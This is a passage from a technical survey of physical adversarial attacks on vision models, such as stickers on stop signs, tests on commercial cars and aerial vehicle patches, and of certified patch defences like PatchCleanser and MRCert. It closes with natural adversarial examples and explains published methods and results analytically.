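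Within two months, Eykholt and colleagues replied in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) with stickers computed for YOLOv2. In their video, the detector found the stop sign only when the camera was close to it, which they argued would be too late for a car to brake safely. The same stickers fooled Faster R-CNN in many frames. That December, three of the four sceptics also changed position. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry made physical objects that fooled both detectors, though only with large perturbations.

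*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt et al., 2018) reports how often the object detector YOLOv2 missed an altered stop sign. With stickers on the sign, YOLOv2 missed it in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. With a poster over the whole sign, it missed the sign in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. The paper also describes a sticker that makes YOLOv2 report a stop sign where there is none.

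This established the first of the three claims. Outdoors, however, YOLOv2 still detected the stickered sign in 84 of 230 frames, so whether the attack succeeds depends on how a car responds to those 84 detections.

### Thirty combinations on four commercial cars

For years, almost no one tested physical attacks on deployed systems. Six studies between 2017 and 2024 hid or faked traffic signs with printed patterns, but only two of them tested a car on the market, one an unnamed model and the other a Tesla. Even *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested no commercial system.

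In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They name five models, including a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry, but do not say which four they tested because of an agreement with the manufacturers. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, with one car (C2) doing both, which makes five pairings of car and sign.

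Wang and colleagues chose the three attacks that had already hidden physical signs from models the attacker could not inspect. These were RP2, the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues; SIB, which Zhao, Zhu and colleagues published in 2019; and FTE, which Jia, Lu and colleagues published in 2022. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. On the original surrogate models, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% as published), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%).

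They computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. They tested each combination three times on the empty roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 metres from the sign, beyond its normal detection range, and approached at 5 miles per hour. A run counted as a success if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, this meant before the car passed it. For a speed limit, it meant just afterwards, because these cars display a new limit only once it applies.

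The table adds up the runs for both surrogates. The second column gives each attack's transfer rate between academic models in its original paper.

| Attack | Published transfer rate | Stop sign, C1 | Stop sign, C2 | Speed limit, C2 to C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked, and the other two, both against C2's stop-sign function, worked every time. RP2 succeeded there only when computed on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when computed on YOLOv5. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the best published rate and had reportedly fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in all 30 of its runs.

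Three runs give little evidence about any single combination, because an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three about 6% of the time. The total is more informative, because attacks failed in 84 of 90 runs across four cars. Map data cannot explain the failures, because the signs had just been put up on a car park roof and were not on any map.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because the figure includes every car that five brands sold that year, while the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands. Their results also show how much systems differ, since two attacks that made C2 miss the stop sign had no effect on C1.

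The success on C2 is still important because it sells in large numbers, and two academic attacks removed a safety-critical sign from its display without access to its software. Wang and colleagues reported this to the manufacturer. They measured only the display and did not test whether any car would have failed to brake.

### Spatial memorisation

While looking for the cause of so many failures, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars keep a sign in memory after it is gone. They parked each car, held up a sign beside the road for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did.

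Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for less than about three seconds, but these three cars store a sign's type and location until they pass that location. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

Storing detected signs makes it harder to hide a real sign from a car and easier to make the car see one that does not exist. One detection is enough to put a sign on the display, so an attacker hiding a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker faking a sign needs to succeed only once.

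Suppose the car can first detect a sign from a distance $d$, drives at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to store a detection. The approach then contains

$$m = \frac{d}{v\,t}$$

detection moments. If $f_j$ is the probability that a hiding attack succeeds at moment $j$, $g_j$ is the same probability for a false sign, and the moments are independent, then

$$P(\text{sign hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P(\text{false sign stored}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - g_j)$$

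The cars stored a sign that was shown for one second, so $t$ is at most one second. At 5 miles per hour, a car that detects a sign from 45 metres away has about 20 one-second intervals before reaching it, compared with about four at 25 miles per hour.

| Attack | One moment | Four moments (25 mph) | Twenty moments (5 mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the sign 90% of the time | 90% | 66% | 12% |
| Creates a false sign 10% of the time | 10% | 34% | 88% |

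An attack that looks strong frame by frame is therefore likely to fail on the roof, while one that looks weak will probably succeed. The table also shows a weakness of the road test. Wang and colleagues drove slowly for safety, which gave the cars several times as many chances to detect the sign as they would have in traffic. The hiding attacks might do better at normal speeds.

An average success rate over all frames doesn't show where in the approach an attack succeeds. If an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always succeeds in the second, the average is 50%, but a car with spatial memorisation will never lose the sign. Wang and colleagues reprinted the three hiding attacks, this time computing them directly on the model under test, and measured success in each five-metre stretch. They then applied the formula at speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour, with storage times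 from 0.05 to 1 second, and averaged the results.

| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average over frames | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Predicted for the whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

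The same calculation gives very different results for false signs. In the white-box tests, SIB's false stop sign fooled the model in about a third as many frames as its hiding attack, but the false sign's predicted success over a whole approach was 87.6%. Across six models that the attacker had not used, the prediction was 64.2% for the false sign and 12.4% for the hiding attack. A refinement that raised one false sign's success from under 70% of frames to over 80% improved the predicted result only from 98.2% to 100%, so it would make little difference on the road. These are all predictions, because Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars.

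Three things limit what the formula can explain. First, memorisation does not match the pattern of results. C1 resisted every attack even though it does not memorise signs, and C2, which does, was the only car that any attack fooled. Wang and colleagues describe memorisation as one potential major factor. Poor transfer from the surrogates to the cars' own models is at least as plausible an explanation for the failures, and a better one for C1.

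The independence assumption is also doubtful. The car sees the same print in the same light throughout an approach, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If the moments were perfectly correlated, the 90% hiding attack would still succeed 90% of the time, however many moments there were. The true success rate over 20 moments is between 12% and 90%. The road tests suggest fairly strong correlation, since every combination either failed or succeeded in all three runs. If the 20 moments in each run were independent, an attack would need about a 99% chance of success at each moment to have even odds of succeeding in all three runs.

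Finally, the formula counts an attack as failed if the car detects the sign at any point before reaching it. In the table, RP2 hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres and mostly fails within 15. At 25 miles per hour, a car braking hard needs about 9 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. If it first detects the sign 8 metres away, it will show the sign on the dashboard but still overrun the line. Eykholt and colleagues made this point about their video in 2017. A measure that took braking distance into account would rate some hiding attacks as more dangerous than the predictions above do.

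### Rebuilding a real scene

Few researchers can test on several cars, and those who can manage only a few runs per pattern. Some papers provide much less evidence. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that their patch consistently achieves high success rates in the physical world, but they support this with example pictures and give no rate. Their figures come from patches pasted into digital images, where three detectors scored an average of 28.3 on one standard dataset with the patch and 50.5 with a plain white square of the same size.

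Pasting a patch into an image is the usual substitute for a physical test. The software rotates, shrinks and darkens the flat pattern to imitate a camera. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, propose a more realistic method:

1. The evaluator photographs a real scene from many angles, and software reconstructs it in three dimensions as a large collection of soft, coloured ellipsoids. The technique is called Gaussian splatting.
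2. An existing attack computes a patch for one view of the scene.
3. The software attaches the patch to the surface of the object in the reconstruction. It fits a plane to that surface to keep the patch from floating, and penalises any change to the rest of the scene.
4. The evaluator renders the scene from thousands of other positions and runs the model on each picture.

The result is a map of the distances and angles at which the patch works, which Yuan and Zhang call its operational envelope.

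To check the method, the researchers printed patches for seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each object. They then rendered each scene from the same camera positions. The table shows how often a vision transformer gave the attacker's chosen label.

| Distance and viewing angle | Real photographs | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
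| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m, 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m, under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m, 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m, 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

The flat overlay fails worst in the third row, where the camera is close to the patch and at a steep angle. A real patch almost never works under these conditions because it appears in the image as a thin, distorted strip, but the overlay still predicts success 60% of the time.

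Yuan and Zhang report that AdvScene is 99.3% consistent with the photographs, compared with 93.5% for the overlay. Both figures compare only overall averages, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. The average size of the error in the eight individual rows is a better measure of accuracy, and it is about 6 percentage points for AdvScene and 19 for the overlay. AdvScene is still clearly better overall, but beyond 3 metres it predicts far too many successes, and the overlay, which predicts too few, is more accurate.

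This matters for driving, where nearly every sign is more than 3 metres away. Yuan and Zhang applied the method to 28 driving scenes recorded by the driverless taxi company Waymo and to 59 scenes centred on single objects. They restrict their main conclusions to near and medium distances, where the check against photographs went well. In the Waymo scenes, the patches made two detectors miss signs seen from close to the viewpoint the patches were computed for. The effect fell off unevenly around that viewpoint, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. The two detectors also had different weak spots, although both were tested on the same patches from the same positions. These patterns seem believable, but the check against photographs covered a classifier and seven objects at short range, so it offers little support for exact rates on road signs.

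In the object-centred scenes, patches computed without EOT had almost no effect away from their original view. Adding changes of perspective, rotation and scale to the optimisation made the patches work from a much wider range of views, whereas adding only blur, noise and compression barely helped. The penalties for unprintable colours and for sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels made little difference. For the colour penalty, this is expected, because the test renders the patch's digital colours without printing them, so unprintable colours do not weaken the patch. The result therefore does not show that attackers can do without the penalty.

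### Patches seen from the air

Attacks on aerial vehicle detectors must also carry over from digital design to physical object, but at a much greater distance. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a YOLOv3 detector with full access to its parameters. They compared a patch on a car's roof with strips on the ground along either three or two sides of the car.

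The tests on digital images measured the proportional drop in the detector's confidence that a car was present. They also measured its mean average precision, a standard score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. Without a patch, that score was 56.2.

| Placement | Confidence lost, optimised patch | Confidence lost, random pattern | Precision score, optimised patch | Precision score, random pattern |
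|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.6% | 29.1% | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Ground, three sides | 85.5% | 20.7% | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Ground, two sides | 67.4% | 15.7% | 10.9 | 39.7 |

Covering a car's roof with a random pattern also lowers the precision score, from 56.2 to 20.0, so only part of an optimised pattern's effect comes from the optimisation.

The physical tests used a roof print of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and ground strips 3.2 metres long, filmed from 40 metres above a street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. Each result is the average confidence with the patch divided by the average without it, so a lower number means a stronger attack. For two stationary cars in sunlight on the street, the roof patch gave ratios of 0.25 and 0.29, and the ground strips gave 0.43 and 0.75. In the car park, ratios for the roof patch ranged from 0.21 to 0.75. The caption credits an earlier study by Du and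 colleagues, published in 2022, so the measurements may not be new.

Woo and Lee conclude that ground strips work best in digital tests and a roof patch works best outdoors. They reasonably explain that a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible, while ground strips work only in the right position relative to the car, which a change of viewpoint or a small placement error can disturb. But the reversal depends on the measure, because the roof patch was also the strongest in the digital tests by the precision score.

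The same problem affects their finding about weather. They trained some patches on images with simulated rain, fog and snow, and report that this did not help. The weather-trained patches were weaker in all six comparisons when judged by lost confidence, but stronger in all six when judged by the precision score.

The ratios and the lost confidence don't measure how often a car escapes detection. A ratio of 0.25 could mean that the detector's confidence fell to a quarter of its normal level in every frame, perhaps low enough to hide the car throughout. It could also mean that the patch hid the car completely in three frames out of four and had no effect in the fourth. In the second case, a system that analyses single photographs would miss the car most of the time, but one that tracks vehicles through a video, or stores detections as three of the four road cars do with signs, would probably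 still find it.

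## Defences against physical attacks

Wang, Liu and colleagues note in their survey that printing and photographing undo many small perturbations, so most physical attackers use a visible pattern instead. The pattern covers only a small region, but the defender doesn't know where it will be, and the attacker can fill it with any colours.

A patch over 5% of a 224 × 224 image covers about 2,500 pixels, or 7,500 values. Each value can change by up to 255 levels, about 32 times as far as a budget of 8/255 allows. In the linear example from the first section, where all the weights have the same size, such a patch could shift the score by up to 7.5, compared with 4.7 for the ε-limited attack. Real models rely on some parts of an image more than others, and the attacker can choose where to put the patch. If the patch covered a region with 20% of the total weight instead of 5%, it could shift the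 score by up to 30. Training a linear model against small perturbations limits its total weight, but much of that weight can still be concentrated in one region.

### Training against glasses and stickers

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested whether two defences built for small perturbations, ordinary adversarial training and randomised smoothing, also stop physical attacks. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to copies of an image (1,000 in this case), classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. The researchers had full access to each network and added their attacks digitally, placing eyeglass frames on photographs of ten people and stickers on 40 stop signs. They counted any wrong label as a successful attack.

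Neither defence worked well against the glasses. The best adversarially trained network, with a budget of 8/255, classified fewer than 40% of the faces correctly under strong attacks. Without an attack, it classified fewer than 70% correctly, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary network. With randomised smoothing, accuracy under attack was below 20% and often close to zero.

Yet adversarial training protected the networks against the perturbations it was designed for. One traffic-sign network, trained with budgets that rose in stages to 16/255, classified 86.8% of signs correctly under PGD at 8/255, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary network. Wu and colleagues concluded that the training used the wrong threat model for physical attacks.

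Their alternative keeps the min-max training but replaces the small perturbation with a rectangle:

1. The defender slides a grey rectangle over a training image and finds the position that raises the loss most.
2. The defender runs PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle, with a budget of half the full colour range.
3. The network trains on the resulting image under its correct label.

The rectangles covered about 10% of a face photograph or 5% of a traffic sign. The search moves the rectangle in steps of five pixels and tries nearly 2,000 positions for every face. A faster version uses the gradient to pick 30 promising positions and tries only those.

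The table shows the results for traffic signs with the best settings for each method. The last column gives accuracy after 1,000 steps of the sticker attack.

| Training | All signs, unaltered | Stop signs, unaltered | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 100% | 25% |
| Small perturbations, up to 16/255 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 100% | 62.5% |
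| Rectangles, full search | 92.5% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Rectangles, faster search | 95.8% | 100% | 84% |

The full search gave the best protection but lowered accuracy on ordinary signs by about six percentage points. The test used only 40 stop signs, so each one accounts for 2.5 points and the difference between the two searches is uncertain. The gains over the other methods are too large to be due to chance.

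The same training also helped against shapes that the networks had not seen in training, including glasses, triangles and a heart. Against an adversarial patch on face photographs, it worked up to a certain size:

| Training | Patch over 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 41.2% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Small perturbations, up to 16/255 | 48.3% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 62.0% | 36.3% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
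| Rectangles, 100 × 50 pixels | 98.7% | 97.8% | 81.2% | 24.2% |

The face network trained on small perturbations did worse than the undefended one against the two smaller patches. The same kind of training helped against patches on traffic signs, so its effect depends on the task.

Training on rectangles gave the face networks no protection against small perturbations. Against perturbations of size 4/255, the network in the last row classified 1.1% of faces correctly, compared with 1.7% for the undefended network. A defender who expects both kinds of attack therefore has to train for both.

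Wu and colleagues simulated every attack digitally. They reasonably argue that this favours the attacker, because a real sticker also has to work when seen through a camera. A stronger attack could still lower these accuracies.

### Finding and removing the patch

A visible patch is easier to locate than a faint change spread over the whole image, so some early defences tried to clean the image before classifying it. One from 2018 looked for a compact region with an unusually strong influence on the output and painted over it. Another, from 2019, smoothed areas where neighbouring pixels differed sharply.

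In 2020, Chiang and colleagues showed that white-box attackers could easily break most defences of this kind by including the cleaning step in the attack. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and a 2023 study as evidence that defences without a proof of robustness are vulnerable.

The eyeglass frames and the patch that hides people were both designed with a smoothness penalty, which reduces the sharp contrasts that the second defence detects. The penalty was meant to help the patterns stay effective when photographed, but it may also help them evade this defence.

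### Two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers every place where the patch could be, without having to locate it. The defence works with any image classifier.

It starts with a set of masks, each of which blanks out one square of the image. Together, the masks must ensure that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever the attacker puts it. Suppose the image is $n$ pixels wide, the largest expected patch is $p$ pixels wide and the defender can afford $k$ mask positions along each side. The distance $s$ between positions and the width $m$ of each mask are then

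$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

For a 32 × 32 patch, about 2% of a 224 × 224 image, six positions along each side give 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels. The defence then classifies an image as follows:

1. It applies each mask in turn and classifies the 36 results. If they all have the same label, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each prediction that differs from the majority, keeps that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks as a second one. If all 36 two-mask predictions match the one-mask prediction, it returns that label.
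3. If no minority prediction passes this test, it returns the majority label.

Suppose a classifier labels a patched stop sign "speed limit" under 34 masks, "stop" under one and "yield" under one. The mask that produced "stop" covers the patch, so a second mask only hides more of an ordinary stop sign, and the label stays "stop". The mask that produced "yield" leaves at least part of the patch visible. When a second mask covers the patch, the label changes to "stop", and the defence rejects "yield".

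The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. Once the attacker adds a patch, one mask still covers it completely, and the image under that mask is identical to the clean image under the same mask. This rules out a wrong answer at each step:

- The 36 predictions cannot all agree on a wrong label, because the mask over the patch gives the right one.
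- A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the right label.
- If the majority is wrong, the right label is in the minority. It passes the second round because every pair of masks that includes the one over the patch gives the right label, so the defence never falls back on the wrong majority.

The argument holds whatever the patch contains, even if the attacker knows the masks and the model's parameters. Besides agreement among the masked predictions, certification requires the clean image and its true label, which researchers have for a test set but not for a new photograph from a camera. A certified accuracy of 62.1% means that no patch of the stated size can cause an error on 62.1% of the test images, but it does not identify which new images are safe.

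PatchCleanser reached 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a vision transformer, against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. The best earlier certified defence reached 26.0% certified and 54.6% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was lower because it needed an architecture in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image.

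The defender must estimate the largest possible patch in advance, and the proof fails if the estimate is too low. For a printed patch, the right estimate depends partly on how close the camera will get. Halving the camera's distance doubles the patch's width and height in the image, so a 32 × 32 pixel patch becomes 64 × 64. PatchCleanser can allow for that size, but its certified accuracy falls to 46.1%.

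The defence is also slow. With 36 masks, it took 0.67 seconds per image, during which a car at 25 miles per hour travels 7.5 metres. With fewer masks, it took 0.08 seconds per image and had a certified accuracy of 44.3% and a clean accuracy of 82.7%.

Detecting an attack may be enough for a system that can ask a person for help. Minority Reports, a 2020 defence, also covers each possible patch position, but it uses disagreement among the resulting predictions only to raise an alarm. By this easier standard, it reached up to 74.3% certified accuracy in tests by Xiang and colleagues. When both defences had about 84% clean accuracy, each certified about 60% of images. An attacker can trigger the alarm on purpose, which could stop a driverless car as effectively as a wrong label.

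*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compared the certificates of several such detectors with their results against patch attacks. The certified share was close to the measured success rate on ImageNet but further below it on traffic signs.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest certified accuracy, 75.5% on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, with 84.5% accuracy on clean images. The defence uses a single round of masks, placed so that wherever the patch is, six of them cover it. If the predictions on the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

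Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover the patch often enough, but not that this vote returns the right label under attack. An attacker might be able to defeat the vote, because they can influence every prediction except those from the six masks that cover the patch. Those six should give the right label. But if just one other prediction is also right, that label appears seven times instead of six, and the defence returns the majority label, which may be wrong. The 75.5% is therefore not yet comparable with PatchCleanser's proof. The single round also needs 1,176 masks at this patch size, according to Lyu and colleagues' formula, so it may not be faster.

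A safer estimate of the best certified accuracy is 64.9%, which Lyu and colleagues list for a 2023 method that improves the training of PatchCleanser's classifier. They list the method's accuracy on clean images as 82.4%.

Training matters even more for traffic signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two ordinary sign classifiers and certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. The classifiers often failed when masks hid part of a sign. After training on masked signs, the same defence certified 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

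Against real attack patterns, the original defence slightly reduced the accuracy of both classifiers, for example from 76.1% to 72.8%. With the new training, their accuracy was 80.9% and 85.7%. These two figures may overstate accuracy against an adaptive attack, because the attack patterns were digital and computed against undefended models. The certified figures don't depend on the choice of attack.

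Zhou and colleagues address a different limitation, the lack of a certificate for images that arrive once the system is in use. A defender could accept a label as certain when every two-mask prediction matches the prediction on the unmasked image. However, an image that has already fooled the classifier cannot pass this test, because the mask over the patch restores the correct label, which disagrees with the unmasked prediction.

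The MRCert defence applies up to four masks and checks whether its label would stay the same if any one patch-sized region of the received image changed. If an attacker has added a patch, the original image is one of these variants, because it differs only in the patched region. If the check passes, the received image and the original must therefore get the same label. This assumes that the image contains at most one patch of the expected size, and it guarantees only that the attacker has not changed the label, since the classifier could have been wrong about the original image.

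Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs. Of the images that had fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate on 35.1% for patches of 16 × 16 pixels and 24.8% for patches of 32 × 32. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, could certify none of these images. With the larger patch, it returned the correct label more often than MRCert (62.2% of the images compared with 49.0%), but it gave no way to tell which of those labels were safe.

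The table compares the defences on clean ImageNet images for a patch of about 2%. The results come from different tests and classifiers.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with improved training | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE, tested by Zhou and colleagues | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask, proof incomplete | 84.5% | 75.5% |

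All of these defences assign one label to an image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that give an image several labels.

### Two patches, whole objects and patterns nearby

The standard certificate assumes a single square patch. If an attacker uses two patches far apart, no single mask covers both, so the proof no longer applies. Xiang and colleagues extended PatchCleanser to this case by treating every pair of masks as one mask. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% patches and 63.2% against one 2% patch.

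The number of checks also grows quickly with the number of patches. With 36 masks, certifying an image against one patch requires checking up to 666 combinations of two masks, and certifying it against two patches would require checking up to 82,251 combinations of four. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor a leading defence of another type could certify any image of 224 × 224 pixels against two patches of 48 × 48.

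Real attacks often use several separate pieces. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a stop sign with a few stickers, so a certificate for one small patch does not apply to their attack. A defender could treat the stickers as one patch, but the mask would then have to cover the whole area between them, including much of the sign. Eyeglass frames raise the same problem, because a square mask large enough to cover them also hides the eyes.

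Certified accuracy falls when a defence must handle patches of different shapes. Xiang and colleagues combined masks of six shapes to allow for any rectangle covering 1% of the image, from a near-square to a thin strip. Certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a 1% square.

Masking does little against a pattern that covers the whole object, such as a poster over a stop sign or the texture of the 3D-printed turtle, because a mask large enough to remove the pattern also removes the object. PatchCleanser still certified 20.5% of ImageNet images against a patch of 112 × 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, probably because parts of the object or its usual surroundings remained visible. With masks large enough for a 192 × 192 patch, accuracy on clean images fell to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among a thousand classes.

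A pattern beside the object is easier to defend against. A mask can remove the toaster patch placed next to a banana and leave the banana intact. The certificate covers this case because it allows for a patch in any position, within the size limit. The strips that Woo and Lee tested on the ground around a car are harder to remove because a single mask over all of them would also hide the car. The strips also target an object detector, and these certificates apply only to classifiers.

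### Checks outside the image model

A system can check the model's output against earlier frames, a map, the rest of the scene or another sensor. The attacker then has to fool the check as well, or cause an error that the check cannot detect.

Checking that labels agree across frames helps most when an attack succeeds on only a minority of them. Suppose a system takes the majority label over 31 frames. If an attack has a 40% chance of succeeding on each frame independently, it wins the vote about 13% of the time, but with a 60% chance it wins about 87% of the time. Frames from one approach to an object are probably not independent, though, and a pattern that produces the same wrong label in most of them would pass the check.

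Cars with spatial memorisation need only one detection to store a sign. A system could also require several, which would make false signs harder to create but real ones easier to hide.

If stickers prevent a car's camera system from detecting a stop sign, the car could still locate the sign using a map that records it, though the tests on commercial cars did not measure this. A map cannot help with a pedestrian or a new temporary sign, which it does not record.

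Context checks can catch an implausible label, such as a rifle in a photograph of an aquarium. They are less useful when the attacker's label fits the scene, such as a speed limit sign on a road.

Using several sensors makes a purely visual attack harder. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so a printed pattern that hides a person from a camera leaves the person's shape in the lidar data. If the camera missed a person 90% of the time and the lidar independently missed them 5% of the time, both would miss them only 4.5% of the time. Lidar helps less with road signs, because stickers on a stop sign don't change its shape.

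An attacker can also design one object to fool both sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues altered the shape of ordinary-looking objects, such as traffic cones, because shape affects both the camera image and the laser measurements. More than 90% of the time, their attack hid the object from systems that combined the two sensors. In simulation, a car running industry-grade driving software hit the object in every run. Optimising a single shape against both sensors made their errors correlated.

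## Natural adversarial examples: unaltered images that fool models

A natural adversarial example is an unaltered real image, selected because models misclassify it although a person would not. Patch certificates don't cover these errors, since they protect against patterns added to an image. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents two test sets of such images, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O.

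### Building the two test sets

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose classes that a model has little excuse for confusing, because mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is a worse fault than mixing up two breeds of terrier. They then worked as follows:

1. They downloaded photographs that users had tagged with one of the classes, from sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, which hosts wildlife pictures.
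2. Two versions of a ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each photograph. If either version got any crop right, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, the researchers deleted the photograph.
3. They thinned out the most common mistakes, such as Persian cat for lynx, so that no confusion appeared more than 15 times.
4. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked clear photographs that showed only one of them.

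The second step is called adversarial filtration. It reduced 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 8,925, and the third step reduced those to 1,452. The students kept 80 and could have kept hundreds more with more time.

ImageNet-O tests whether a model assigns suitably low confidence to images from classes it was not trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues took pictures from a larger version of ImageNet and removed those belonging to the usual 1,000 classes. From the rest, they kept pictures that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence, and chose 2,000 of them by hand. One example is a *Tyrannosaurus*, which looks rather like a triceratops, one of the 1,000 classes.

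The ImageNet-O test mixes ordinary pictures with pictures from outside the model's known classes, then flags those on which the model is least confident. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that come from outside the known classes, and recall is the share of all such pictures that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 16.7%, because the unknown pictures make up a sixth of the mixture.

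| Model | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-O score |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% | 16.2% |
| VGG-16 | 2.6% | 16.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| ResNeXt-101, largest version | 10.2% | 20.5% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% | 24.8% |

Ordinary classifiers usually identify at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs correctly in the 200 classes that ImageNet-A covers. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students identified about 90% of ImageNet-A images correctly.

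### Attacking by choosing

The word "adversarial" can fit unaltered images, because a person who can only choose which photograph to submit may still be an attacker. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, also calls these images "hard-negative examples", which suits a test set that researchers built to find weak points.

Suppose a model misclassifies a share $q$ of all photographs, and the attacker has $n$ independent ones. The chance that at least one of them fools the model is

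$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If a model misclassifies 1% of photographs, an attacker who tries 500 has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that fools it, and an even chance after only 69. An accuracy of 99% therefore offers little protection against someone who picks the inputs.

The formula assumes that the photographs are independent, but 500 frames of the same scene would tend to fail or succeed together. The attacker must also be willing to use any photograph in the collection. This might suit a seller of forbidden goods who has many pictures, but not someone who needs to get one particular picture past a filter.

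Testing the photographs on the target is a query attack without a perturbation. At an error rate of 1%, an attacker makes 99 flagged queries on average before the first success, not many more than the 79 that the modified RayS attack needed against a commercial detector of sexual images. The photographs need not resemble one another, so a stateful detector that looks for similar queries would not detect the attack.

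An attacker with a surrogate model doesn't need to query the target. This is a transfer attack in which the attacker selects photographs that fool the surrogate instead of using its gradient to alter them. ImageNet-A is direct evidence that this works, since photographs selected with ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 about 98% of the time.

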